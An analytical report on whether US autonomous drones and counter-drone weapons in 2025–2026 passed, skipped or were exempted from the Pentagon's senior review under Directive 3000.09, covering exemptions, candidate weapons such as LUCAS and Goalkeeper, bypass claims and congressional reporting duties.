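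Items on the "Blue List" for drones have security approval, and all units may buy and operate them on military installations. The list mainly covers components, supply chains and cybersecurity, along with user ratings. A listing does not show that senior officials have approved a drone to select targets, though a hurried buyer might think it does.

Hegseth's January 2026 Department of War memo on AI strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation" and sets up Swarm Forge, a project in which elite combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. All of that can happen before senior review, since experiments do not count as fielding. Using experimental drones against an enemy in a war zone would be operational use, and would need approval if the drones selected their own targets. Troops might keep calling it an experiment and go without review, but there is no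 public case of this.

A software update can add autonomy to a drone. The July 2025 Department of Defense memo calls for software updates "within hours" and for nightly retraining of AI models on each day's data. Each update needs an automated cybersecurity check and "expedited command authorization". Defense One reports that DAWG wants software it can load onto any cheap drone, and that the Pentagon chose Shield AI's Hivemind, an AI pilot, for its low-cost LUCAS attack drone. An AI pilot does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon.

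Suppose a drone outlines vehicles on the operator's screen and homes in on the one the operator picks. A software update then lets it attack any outlined vehicle if jamming cuts the radio link. The airframe and warhead stay the same, but the drone is now an autonomous weapon system, so the change would need senior review. A cybersecurity check might not reveal that, because the new software could be secure.

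For an autonomous weapon that has already passed review, gradual change is harder to catch. Thirty nights of retraining could together change the weapon enough to require a new review, even if no single update did. Rapid updating is documented policy, but an unreviewed change of either kind is only a possibility.

The services make the first judgment on whether a weapon is exempt from review. Hegseth's 2025 memo gives them an incentive to call weapons semi-autonomous, because it calls for rating contracting officers and program executives by "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness". An official can avoid a review of unknown length by describing a drone as attacking only targets that an operator has selected.

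The description will often be accurate, but it can be debatable, as in Just Security's example of a swarm chasing a scattered tank formation. Frequent small purchases also mean more of these judgments, which no senior official has to check. Deliberate mislabeling has not been documented, though the incentive and the lack of checking have been.

None of the drone orders grants a waiver of senior review in advance. But the June 2026 memo puts most of the officials who would arrange one on the manager's executive board. The Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers, chairs the board, and its named members include three of the four officials who can request one. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, is not named, but the Deputy Secretary can add people.

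Because the board brings those officials together, the Pentagon could decide on a waiver quickly. The board could also speed up proper reviews, since the reviewers would already know the programs when the paperwork arrived. A waiver would still require "urgent military need", but officials may find that need more easily now that Hegseth has told the department to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Routine use of waivers is only a possibility.

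Speed may also affect the separate legal review. Michael Meier, in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), warned that letting lower-level units buy drones could bring new weapons to the battlefield without anyone checking that troops can use them lawfully. Senior Pentagon lawyers now conduct these reviews. Meier wants military lawyers closer to the front to conduct them with the senior lawyers' help, and to consider a new review whenever a weapon changes significantly. His proposal would let legal review keep up with the pace Hegseth wants. Its weakness is that a unit's lawyer would be judging a weapon requested by the lawyer's own commander.

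### Was senior review ever the obstacle?

Most of the drones bought so far probably did not need senior review, so the review probably did not delay them. CSIS notes that today's unmanned systems depend on a link to a human operator, who identifies the target and fires. The small drones the Army set out to buy in 2025 were largely first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera. If the pilot steers such a drone all the way to impact, it may count as a manually guided munition, which the directive does not cover. If the drone homes in on a target the pilot has chosen, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

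Officials described more mundane obstacles. Hegseth's 2025 memo deals with purchasing rules, airworthiness standards, radio frequencies, battery certification and access to airspace. Breaking Defense found in 2024 that some soldiers had hesitated to fly small drones because losing one could start an investigation into missing property. Hegseth responded by classifying small drones as consumable. More advanced projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's robot ships, were still experimental in 2023, according to Breaking Defense, and the directive's reviews did not yet apply to them.

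This argument is convincing for the purchases of 2023 to 2025, but it depends on operators continuing to choose the targets. DAWG is looking for software that can coordinate many drones at once. If one operator took ten seconds to confirm each target, confirming one target for each of 1,000 drones would take almost three hours. Defense One reports growing anxiety in Congress that the directive cannot work at this scale, and calls human-in-the-loop oversight of thousands of systems a "mathematical impossibility".

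The directive does not require a person to approve each drone's attack, so large numbers of drones do not make compliance impossible. A commander can select one tank formation as the target for a hundred drones, and they remain semi-autonomous. If the drones search an area and choose their own targets, they need senior review, but one pair of approvals could cover 10,000 identical drones.

Reviewers would find a wide variety of drones much harder to handle than a large number of them. Hegseth wants hundreds of approved products. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure on the Joint Staff, told reporters in April that DAWG would not buy "one set baseline" forever, according to Breaking Defense. He described a capability that grows in increments. If those increments include drones that select their own targets, officials will have to decide each time whether the last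 approval still covers the new version.

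## Do counter-drone weapons need senior review?

Most counter-drone weapons do not need senior review. The 2023 directive exempts them if an operator selects the targets, if they defend a staffed base or a vehicle while an operator supervises, or if they only jam. An interceptor needs the review if it operates without supervision, is used for anything other than defense, or targets people. Hegseth's autumn 2026 counter-drone memo apparently did not change those limits, but it sped up several of the ordinary approvals that even exempt weapons need.

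### How many seconds an operator has

Base commanders have good reason to want counter-drone weapons that fire automatically. Through August 2026, more than 115 drone or missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment, according to an Associated Press analysis cited in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

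Suppose a base's sensors identify incoming drones 3 kilometers away, and its weapons must hit them before they come within 500 meters. That leaves 2,500 meters in which to shoot them down. If N drones arrive together at v meters per second and one operator approves the shots one at a time, they have 2,500 / (v × N) seconds per drone. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New DoD Policy* gives a top speed of 288 miles per hour (129 meters per second) for the Pentagon's "Group 3" drones, which weigh 55 to 1,320 pounds. A slower drone might fly at 60 miles per hour (27 meters per second).

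| Drones arriving together | Seconds per drone at 60 mph | Seconds per drone at 288 mph |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 93 | 19 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

These figures overstate the time available because they leave out the interceptor's flight time. If it needs five seconds to travel 500 meters, the operator facing one fast drone has about 14 seconds instead of 19. Even without counting flight time, an operator who takes five seconds to check each target could handle 18 of the slow drones or three of the fast ones, so the base would need 17 operators for 50 fast drones. Sensors that identified the drones at 5.5 kilometers would double the available time, which would help much more against ten drones than against fifty.

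The arithmetic favors automation, but it doesn't always require an autonomous weapon as the directive defines it. An operator may select a specific group of targets, so one approval could cover all 50 drones and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. This works less well if more drones keep arriving from other directions or mix with friendly aircraft. The software would then have to decide which objects belong to the group, and the operator would no longer be selecting all the targets.

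### One interceptor in three settings

Consider a small interceptor drone that a base launches to ram other drones.

| How the base uses it | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each shot | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| It attacks incoming drones automatically while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it defends a base with people on it against fast or massed attacks |
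| It roams and attacks drones without supervision | Autonomous | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

A manufacturer might well sell the same interceptor with both a manual and an automatic mode. If the Pentagon intends to use both, the weapon has to qualify for an exemption in its automatic mode, even if operators approve each shot in peacetime.

The exemption for automatic base defense is narrower than the usual label "defensive" suggests. It covers only bases with personnel, so an automatic gun guarding an unattended radar station would need senior review. The weapon must also be used for "local defense," which the directive doesn't define. The attack must be fast or massed. One drone at 288 miles per hour could count as fast, and fifty at 60 miles per hour could count as massed.

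A lone drone hovering over a runway to take pictures is probably neither a fast nor a massed attack. Guidance that Hegseth signed on 8 December 2025 widened the area that base commanders may defend and identified unauthorized drone surveillance as a threat (DefenseScoop, 2026). Commanders therefore have more freedom to act against such a drone, but the directive's exemption is no wider. If an operator selects the surveillance drone as the target, the interceptor is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. A weapon meant to shoot down surveillance drones automatically would need review, on a strict reading of the directive. A base with an exempt interceptor should therefore use its automatic mode only when a fast or massed attack is expected.

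To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operator stop an engagement even when the system fails, and the directive's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. An interceptor that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link to the operator therefore loses the exemption, unless the operator has another way to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Engineers could design it to break off its attack when it loses the link, but an attacker could then defeat it with a jammer. A base's interceptors may need senior review if they are meant to keep attacking through jamming.

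Roaming alone does not trigger the review. An interceptor that patrols above a base under supervision and intercepts incoming drones can still be providing local defense. It would need senior approval, even with an operator watching throughout, if it followed the surviving drones back and destroyed the truck that launched them, because it would no longer be intercepting an attack. Targeting the launch crew would also require approval, because the crew are people rather than materiel.

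### Jammers, lasers and crewed aircraft

The rules for jammers are looser because the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require supervision. A jammer could cut the radio links of every hostile drone it detected, without supervision, and not need senior review. It would still need the testing that the directive requires of all covered weapons, because a jammed drone can fall on someone. If a system instead took control of a drone by hacking its software, the Pentagon might classify it as a cyber capability, which would exempt it from the whole directive, including the testing rules.

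Lasers should probably be treated like guns under the directive. In October 2026 the Pentagon named four directed-energy weapons as the first systems to be fielded and tested in a program to defend US bases from drones (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). The directive does not define "kinetic", so a service might argue that a laser qualifies for the same exemption as a jammer. But that exemption also requires the force to be non-lethal, and a laser that can burn through a drone could injure or kill a pilot, so the exemption for supervised base defense fits it better.

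The exemption for base defense probably covers deliberate automatic fire at a crewed enemy bomber, even though the crew may die, because "materiel" in ordinary military usage includes aircraft. Excluding such fire would be strange, since air-defense missiles have long had automatic modes for use against aircraft. An automatic jammer aimed at the bomber's navigation would fit less easily under the exemption for non-lethal force, because the jamming might be lethal.

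The other problem is mistaken identity, which is more pressing in the United States. Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, according to Newsweek, and many bases are near airports. On 9 February 2026, Customs and Border Protection personnel at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a borrowed Pentagon laser at what they took for drug-cartel drones. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that the targets were metallic party balloons and that aviation authorities then closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The personnel had not coordinated the shots with those authorities.

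People made that mistake, so requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented it. The border officers who borrowed the weapon also belonged to another department, so the directive's rules on use did not bind them. Its rules on design and testing still apply to weapons that the Pentagon develops.

Operators of a weapon exempt from senior review still need legal authority to fire it. Within the United States, part of that authority comes from the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which lets the Secretary of Defense authorize action against drones that threaten certain facilities. The statute covers only unmanned aircraft, so it would not authorize a base to shoot at a small plane that its software had mistaken for a drone.

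### The joint task force

Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025 to lead the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The Army leads the task force, which reports to the Deputy Secretary and replaced an office dating from 2020, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Army to Lead New Counter-Drone Task Force*. In the founding memo, Hegseth called for "speed over process". The director received special hiring privileges and authority to buy equipment, Army Technology reported. The memo, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Establishment of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025), lists five reference documents, including an older directive on countering small drones, but not Directive 3000.09.

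The task force inherited "unclear and inconsistent policies" that the Pentagon's inspector general had found were leaving important bases exposed to drones, according to the Department of War. The December 2025 guidance consolidated about ten outdated memos, according to the department's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. In its first six months, the task force made more than $30 million in rapid purchases and led Domestic Shield, formerly Replicator 2, the counter-drone successor to the original Replicator.

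In June 2026 Hegseth put the task force under the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War memo that created the post gives the manager oversight of the task force's missions and funding, and makes the task force's director responsible for counter-drone systems across the portfolio. None of these documents gives the task force a vote in senior review. But it reports to the official who can waive the review, so a waiver request would pass through few offices.

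Joint Interagency Task Force-401 has partly different needs at home than in war. Its commander, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told reporters that some battlefield options are "just not well-suited" to the homeland, according to the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*. Ross wants weapons that bring drones down with little damage around them. Such weapons would reduce the harm from hitting a wrong target, but they would not make the choice of target more accurate.

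Outsiders may learn less than they might have about how the services test these weapons. In April 2026 the inspector general announced an evaluation of how the services carried out the task force's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The Department of War's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026) shows that on 8 June the office changed the objective to determining whether the systems work together. The revised evaluation may not reveal whether each system reliably picks the right target.

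### The autumn 2026 memo and its correction

On 2 October 2026, the Pentagon released Hegseth's five-page memo on counter-drone approvals, dated 28 September. In it, he tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary based on the department's release, describes the changes to particular approvals.

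| Approval | What the memo orders | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate on military networks | A single process for tested and validated systems, set up within 30 days | Cuts the wait from months to days or weeks |
| Use of radio frequencies | A review of the request process, with recommendations for speeding it up | No immediate cut |
| Weapons safety review | No repeat for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk | Removes some repeat reviews |
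| Legal review | Completion generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, with results shared | Shortens the review |

Officials who refuse a request to use a counter-drone system must explain the refusal in writing to the task force. If officials have not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Officials may grant interim or conditional approvals when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. They should use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions.

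Neither account mentions Directive 3000.09 or senior review. The department says the memo leaves existing policies on the operational use of counter-drone systems unchanged. Even temporary operational use counts as fielding, so if a weapon needs senior review, an interim approval under the memo cannot replace it.

The memo could still pressure the reviewers. A counter-drone office could argue that the reviewers are among the approval authorities covered by the 30-day rule. Even then, missing the deadline would lead to a notice to Hegseth's office, not automatic approval. Hegseth also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, echoing his July 2025 drone memo.

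The "corrected copy", dated 5 November, made only minor changes. Vincent, who saw it, reported on 10 November that it removed references to a deputy general counsel who handles legal work for the portfolio manager's programs. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The correction also removed a sentence that described the task force as part of the portfolio manager's organization, although the June memo that placed the task force there remains in effect.

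The corrected copy drops the original's provision that the deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review". That provision appeared among instructions about legal support, so the phrase probably referred to a review by lawyers. Even if it meant the approval before fielding that the directive requires, deleting it could not cancel that requirement. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the correction.

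The memo clearly affects safety certification. A weapons safety review covers hazards such as a warhead exploding in storage or a laser blinding people nearby, and it makes sense not to repeat that work at every base. Deciding what counts as the same use is harder. Suppose a service tests an interceptor in an empty desert and then sends it to a coastal base with birds, fishing boats and light aircraft. Officials might regard base defense as the same use in both places. But the directive requires the service to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and do more tests if the changes make them necessary.

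The memo keeps the directive's testing requirements, and its fast track for network approvals applies only to systems that have passed tests. But it discourages officials from delaying or denying approval, because they must record either decision as a "risk of inaction". The published accounts describe no similar record for an approval that proves too hasty. A safety official who wants two more weeks of trials has to justify the wait and may decide not to ask for them, which matters most for weapons exempt from senior review.

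### Is the exemption too broad?

The exemption for base defense looks deliberate and fairly well drawn. Incoming drones can leave an operator less than a second for each target, a mistake usually destroys an object, and the operator can intervene. The United States made a similar case at the UN talks in 2018 when it defended automatic protection against missiles. Requiring three officials to review every such system would take up their time without giving crews more time to respond. The exemption does not cover the attack on a launch crew described above.

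That defense is weaker for the more loosely worded exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Suppose an armed escort accompanies attack drones into enemy territory and automatically destroys air-defense launchers along the route. The launchers are materiel, and destroying them protects the drones, so a service could call the escort exempt even though it is taking part in an offensive and the launchers have crews.

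The exemption covers "defending" deployed vehicles, and clearing a path for a strike probably goes beyond defense, at least when the launcher has not fired or locked its radar on the drones. The service would make that judgment first, though there is no public case of a service using the exemption to clear a path for a strike.

An interceptor drone that can find and ram another drone may need only new software to ram a parked aircraft or a truck. The directive already requires approval for such a change, but enforcement depends on someone noticing it. The overdue update could limit the exemption for uncrewed vehicles to local defense against fast or massed attacks, as the 2023 directive does for bases and crewed platforms. A service would then find it much harder to claim that an attack escort is exempt.

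## Which weapons are known to have passed, skipped or been excused from senior review?

No weapon is publicly known to have passed senior review, received a waiver, or reached troops without a required review. The only weapons outsiders can classify with some confidence are air defenses such as the Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, whose automatic modes fit the exemption for defending bases and crewed ships. The Pentagon has given one clear answer about other weapons, in 2019, and has since declined to give another. Web searches found no reported approvals or waivers, but they did not cover budget documents or contract notices, where a program might list a review among its planned milestones.

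### From a flat denial to no comment

In 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, cited by Human Rights Watch, also found no weapon known to have gone through the process.

Breaking Defense wrote that the statement could mean either that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or that any weapon that did had received a waiver. The military services make the first judgment on whether a weapon needs review, so the statement would also fit a case in which a service wrongly decided that its weapon was exempt and did not submit it.

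The simplest explanation is still the most likely, because automatic air defenses were exempt, homing missiles generally counted as semi-autonomous, and the most ambitious robotic weapons were still experimental. But the word "required" is consistent with all three explanations.

The Pentagon stopped giving clear answers around the time of the 2023 revision. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new text took effect, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that when the group asked how officials had used the review process, the Pentagon replied that it could not comment on specific weapons.

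Reporters also could not find out which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Michael Horowitz, whose office had led the revision, confirmed only that "lots of conversations" were going on about different systems. In September 2023 a spokesperson wrote that the department was always evaluating potential systems to see which reviews they needed, but could not discuss any particular one. When the reporter asked whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapons at all, and whether silence was its official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add.

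At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI, whom DefenseScoop did not name, said "We have started that process" and indicated that the details were classified. This is the closest thing to public confirmation that a review has taken place. It probably means that at least one weapon was in the process or about to enter it, but the expert may have meant only that the new working group had begun sorting out which weapons needed review. The expert did not say that anyone had approved a weapon.

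That November, a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

Officials talked much more about autonomous warfare in 2025 and 2026 but did not say any more about the reviews than before. The closest any of them came to a new denial was in June 2026, when an official told NOTUS that an operator had "always been in the loop". Ships' automatic guns can fire without an operator in the loop, so the claim is poor evidence about the reviews.

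A month later Just Security reported that there were no accounts of the United States deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no Pentagon statement ruling it out. The article also suggests that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorize such deployments. That doesn't follow, because the directive explains how officials can approve an autonomous weapon but does not list the weapons they have approved.

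### Five outcomes that look alike from outside

When troops begin using a new attack drone, outsiders usually see a press release, a video and perhaps a contract, none of which shows how the drone got through the directive's rules. It could have done so in five main ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Outcome | What happened inside the Pentagon | Evidence that would identify it |
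|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and approved | Three senior officials approved the weapon at each required stage | The signed approvals, or the package of papers that the working group prepares for the officials |
| Exempt as a defense or a non-lethal weapon | The service decided that the weapon fit one of those exemptions | The service's written decision, plus design documents showing, for a supervised defense, that operators can stop it and that it selects only equipment |
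| Classed as semi-autonomous | The service decided that operators would select every target or target group | The written decision, plus manuals and software settings that leave no intended autonomous mode |
| Waived | The Deputy Secretary set the review aside for urgent military need | The signed waiver or, under the recent reporting law, a notice to Congress |
| Fielded in breach | Troops received a weapon that needed approval and had neither approval nor a waiver | Proof that the weapon was meant to select its own targets, that no exemption applied, and that no approval or waiver existed |

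Congress should now be able to identify waivers more easily than reviews that weapons passed or skipped. The Pentagon has 30 days to notify Congress of a waiver. According to AGORA, the notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it will last. The Pentagon may put details in a classified annex, so the public could still learn nothing.

A breach is much harder to prove, because an investigator has to rule out the other four outcomes. Video of a drone hitting a truck would not show whether a person or the software chose the truck, and even wreckage might not. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described attacks in Libya with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, and some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its targets without an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The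 best evidence would be the drone's mission data and its crew's orders, which militaries rarely release.

An exempt weapon can also look like one that breaches the directive. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog carrying supplies. Under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, it might carry an automatic cannon and fight an enemy tank formation it happened to come near, without senior approval. Kallenborn reads "defending" very broadly, but a service could adopt his reading, and an outsider who saw the robot fire would not know whether it was exempt or had skipped a required review.

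Weapons still in research may already choose their own targets on a test range, but they need no senior approval until formal development begins.

### Six candidates

The weapons below come up often in discussions of American autonomous weapons or have been reported on in unusual detail. Their categories are inferences from public descriptions, because the Pentagon has not published its own classifications.

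| Weapon | Documented autonomy | Likely category | Fielding or combat use | Public evidence of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS, a one-way attack drone | Copes with jamming by itself; software for swarming is planned | Semi-autonomous, if crews choose its targets before launch | Combat in Iran in 2026 | None; a general offered a classified briefing |
| Small attack drones in the Drone Dominance program | Some recognize targets over the last 100 meters | Semi-autonomous, if pilots choose the targets | Deliveries planned from March 2026, at first mostly for training | None |
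| Altius 600 and 700 | Recognize and track targets; coordinate with other drones | Semi-autonomous as reportedly used | In the field, with an operator approving each attack | None |
| Goalkeeper, a drone launched from ships | Designed to find and attack vessels | Autonomous in its attack role, if it works as described | Trials, including in Ukraine | None |
| Whiplash, an armed jet ski | Steers itself; its role in choosing targets is unclear | Uncertain | Trials, including on the Black Sea | None |
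| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters | Advanced autonomy, but its role in choosing targets is unclear | Uncertain | Experimental in early 2023 | None; research needed no approval |

The **Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS)** is the best-known candidate because the United States has used it in a war. On 3 March 2026, US Central Command announced that its drone task force had launched one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, in the strikes on Iran, and listed LUCAS among the weapons used. The command declined to answer more detailed questions, according to Aerospace America.

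Two days later, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona tried to get those details at a hearing transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). Kelly said that LUCAS had documented autonomous protection against jamming and, he believed, some ability to swarm. He asked whether AI was helping with targeting decisions in the war. Major General Steven Marks, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, replied that he could not describe LUCAS's internals in an open hearing and offered a classified briefing. Kelly then put off his questions about who had validated the system and what human oversight existed when a drone selected or confirmed a target.

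Kelly also asked Marks to set LUCAS aside and say whether a person must make the final decision to strike. Marks answered that every weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict. That is true but doesn't answer the question, because the law of armed conflict does not sort weapons into the directive's categories. He did not mention senior review.

None of this shows that LUCAS needed the review. The drone is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed-136, which typically flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. If American crews use LUCAS in the same way, a person selects each target and the drone is semi-autonomous. Navigating through jamming or flying in formation does not change that.

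The Hivemind software planned for LUCAS could change the drone's category. TWZ, a defense news site, reported that the software is meant for swarming and "autonomous teaming". It is unclear from public descriptions whether it will only divide approved targets among the drones or let them search an area and choose their own targets. Letting them choose their own would require senior review.

The Pentagon could also have waived the review for LUCAS because a war was starting. Kelly's committee would be entitled to notice of a waiver. His questions are only weak evidence that it received none, because notice might not have been due yet, or it might have been in a classified annex that he could not discuss in public.

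**Small attack drones.** Drone Dominance is the Pentagon's program for buying cheap attack drones in bulk. Its manager, Travis Metz, said at the same hearing that some drones in the program's first competition used automated target recognition for the last 100 meters. He also told senators that operators were "on the loop" all the time.

Taken literally, Metz's assurance would mean that the program's attack drones need senior review, because drones that a person only supervises still require it. Metz more likely meant only that people stay in charge. The program mostly concerns drones that a pilot steers through a camera, and these are semi-autonomous if the pilot picks the target before the software takes over.

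When the pilot chose the target therefore matters. At 60 miles per hour, a drone covers 100 meters in less than four seconds. A pilot who had already chosen the target would lose little by handing over control. But if the pilot sent the drone toward a group of vehicles and let the software pick one, there would hardly be time to review the choice. Whether the drone was autonomous would then depend on whether the pilot had selected that specific group.

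Metz said the Pentagon's lawyers were involved at every step to address the laws of armed conflict. That suggests some legal scrutiny, which is separate from approval by the three senior officials.

The program probably treated the drones as semi-autonomous, though the schedule is only weak evidence for this. The competition ended on 1 March 2026, and the program planned to order 30,000 drones within days and begin deliveries that month. Officials could hardly have completed a new senior review in that time. However, the drones could have been reviewed earlier, and deliveries purely for training would not count as fielding. Metz expected most of the drones to go to training but assumed that troops would use them in combat if needed, which makes it harder to classify the deliveries as purely for training.

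Later purchases are more likely to raise the question of senior review. Metz said the second competition, planned for August 2026, would push companies toward drones that can cope with jamming and do not need a pilot to fly them continuously. Owen West, the program's senior adviser, wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third competition.

**Altius and Switchblade.** A loitering munition's category depends on how the Pentagon intends crews to use it, not on how it is marketed. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop". That would make it operator-supervised and, as an attack weapon, subject to senior review. The Pentagon can still class it as semi-autonomous if it intends crews to approve each attack, which they reportedly do.

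Earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, they could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, but a person piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive.

**Goalkeeper and Whiplash**, two Navy-related projects, come closest to the kind of weapon the review was intended for. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses them at length. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, learned about them while writing a book on Project Maven, the military's best-known AI program.

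Goalkeeper is an aerial drone that can take off from the side of a ship. Its developers, including the Office of Naval Research, first meant it to defend ships and then tried to turn it into an attack weapon. That change would take it outside the exemption for weapons that defend crewed ships. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions an aerial drone under development that "selects and fires at maritime targets", apparently Goalkeeper.

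Whiplash adds weapons and autonomous software to jet skis, which American industry can produce in large numbers. Whether Whiplash chooses its own targets is less clear. Just Security lists it among projects that "could eventually" become fully autonomous weapons, while Kraus already describes autonomous armed watercraft. A boat that steers itself to a target an operator has picked would still be semi-autonomous.

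Manson reports that early versions of both weapons were tested in and around Ukraine, and that the CIA took Goalkeeper drones to the region to see how well their software worked. Such tests would count as fielding only if the Pentagon used the weapons against a real enemy.

To establish a breach, investigators would need to know whether either weapon attacked a Russian target, whether its software selected that target, and who was operating it. The operator matters because the directive binds the Pentagon but not the CIA or Ukraine's armed forces. Manson's account does not include this information, so the trials are worth investigating but are not evidence of a violation.

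Manson said in March 2026 that Goalkeeper and Whiplash "aren't quite there". Both programs continue, but officials no longer use those names in public, so an approval could appear under a name that few outsiders would connect with either weapon.

The evidence on the Air Force's uncrewed jets, the **Collaborative Combat Aircraft**, dates from early 2023. Breaking Defense described them as experimental at the time, so the lack of a senior review then was normal.

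That is weak evidence about the jets now. If the Air Force intends them to select their own targets, they need approval before formal development, unless the Deputy Secretary waives it. If a pilot in a nearby fighter selects the targets, the jets can be semi-autonomous however well they fly themselves. Their size and cost don't affect this.

Drone swarms are not a separate category either. Manson describes a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for swarms that obey spoken commands, with leading AI companies among the competitors. An order such as "go left" only directs the swarm's movement, but the swarm would become an autonomous weapon if it then chose which vehicles or ships to attack.

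### Do the bypass claims hold up?

Several published claims could leave a reader thinking that a weapon has already escaped the review. None of them establishes that.

The most specific case concerns the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile. Around the time of the Pentagon's 2019 denial, the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, wrote that the missile could "pick out vehicles to attack without human say-so". The Pentagon was asking Congress for $367.3 million to buy 1,051 of them. Together, the denial and the Center's account seem to describe an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon was buying without senior review.

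But the missile could still count as semi-autonomous under the directive's allowance for weapons that lock on after launch. Showing that the Army bypassed senior review would require evidence that it intended crews to fire the missile into an area without first selecting a target or a specific group of targets.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the broader claim that the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits in February is a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This is a prediction based on a contract dispute, in which the Pentagon refused to let a supplier decide how it could use AI. The Pentagon could hold that position whether it follows its own review or ignores it.

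Human Rights Watch made a better-supported criticism in 2023, when it called the waiver power a loophole. But there is no public evidence that a Deputy Secretary has used it. Breaking Defense raised waivers only as one possible explanation for the 2019 statement, which is not evidence that any were granted.

The introduction to Manson's podcast interview refers to "fully autonomous weapons already being tested". Manson's own account is more cautious. Testing is also an ordinary stage of research that the directive permits before senior review, so it would not count as a bypass.

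### How much the silence reveals

Under the Pentagon's practice since 2023, a reporter who asks about a weapon gets the same refusal whether officials approved it, waived the review or never considered it. A refusal is therefore almost no evidence about any one weapon. The change from a clear denial in 2019 to a refusal in 2023, together with the unnamed expert's remark that the process had started, makes it somewhat more likely that a weapon had entered review, but doesn't show how the review ended.

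A military service could have followed or broken the directive's rules without leaving a public trace. The directive does not require officials to announce their decisions, and the services have an ordinary military reason to keep a weapon's software secret, since an enemy who knew how it recognized targets could try to fool it.

Technical problems may partly explain why little is publicly known about senior reviews. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not worked well on the drones meant for a war with China. Developers adapted Maven's software to recognize Chinese warships, and it sometimes identified a destroyer, but they struggled to fit it to many kinds of drone and often received the algorithms late. In another test, an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, capsized the boat towing it and turned toward that boat's captain in the water.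 The team stopped the test and wrote new safety procedures. Weapons with such problems should not be close to approval for fielding, so senior officials may have had few cases to decide.

That explanation gets weaker as the technology improves. It also depends on programs that reporters happened to find. Kraus notes that Project Maven's budget is classified and that the Pentagon has exempted the project from public-records requests for years. Manson needed hundreds of interviews to reconstruct its history. Reporters might learn about a senior review the same way, but possibly years after troops started using the weapon.

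The Pentagon could disclose more without describing any weapon. Yearly totals of approvals, refusals and waivers would show whether officials use the process, though they would not count weapons that a service had wrongly kept out of it. A total might occasionally hint at a secret program, but in 2019 the Pentagon said publicly that no weapons had been required to undergo review.

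## What must the Pentagon tell Congress, and would new law fix the rules in place?

The Pentagon must notify Congress when it changes the directive or waives senior review, and it must report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. None of these duties requires it to keep the review. In June 2026 a Senate committee voted to write the review into law, but news searches into early December found no final defense bill. Hegseth could therefore still abolish the review by signing a new directive.

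### Three duties already in law

Congress created these duties in three successive defense authorization acts. Each act requires the Pentagon to inform the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

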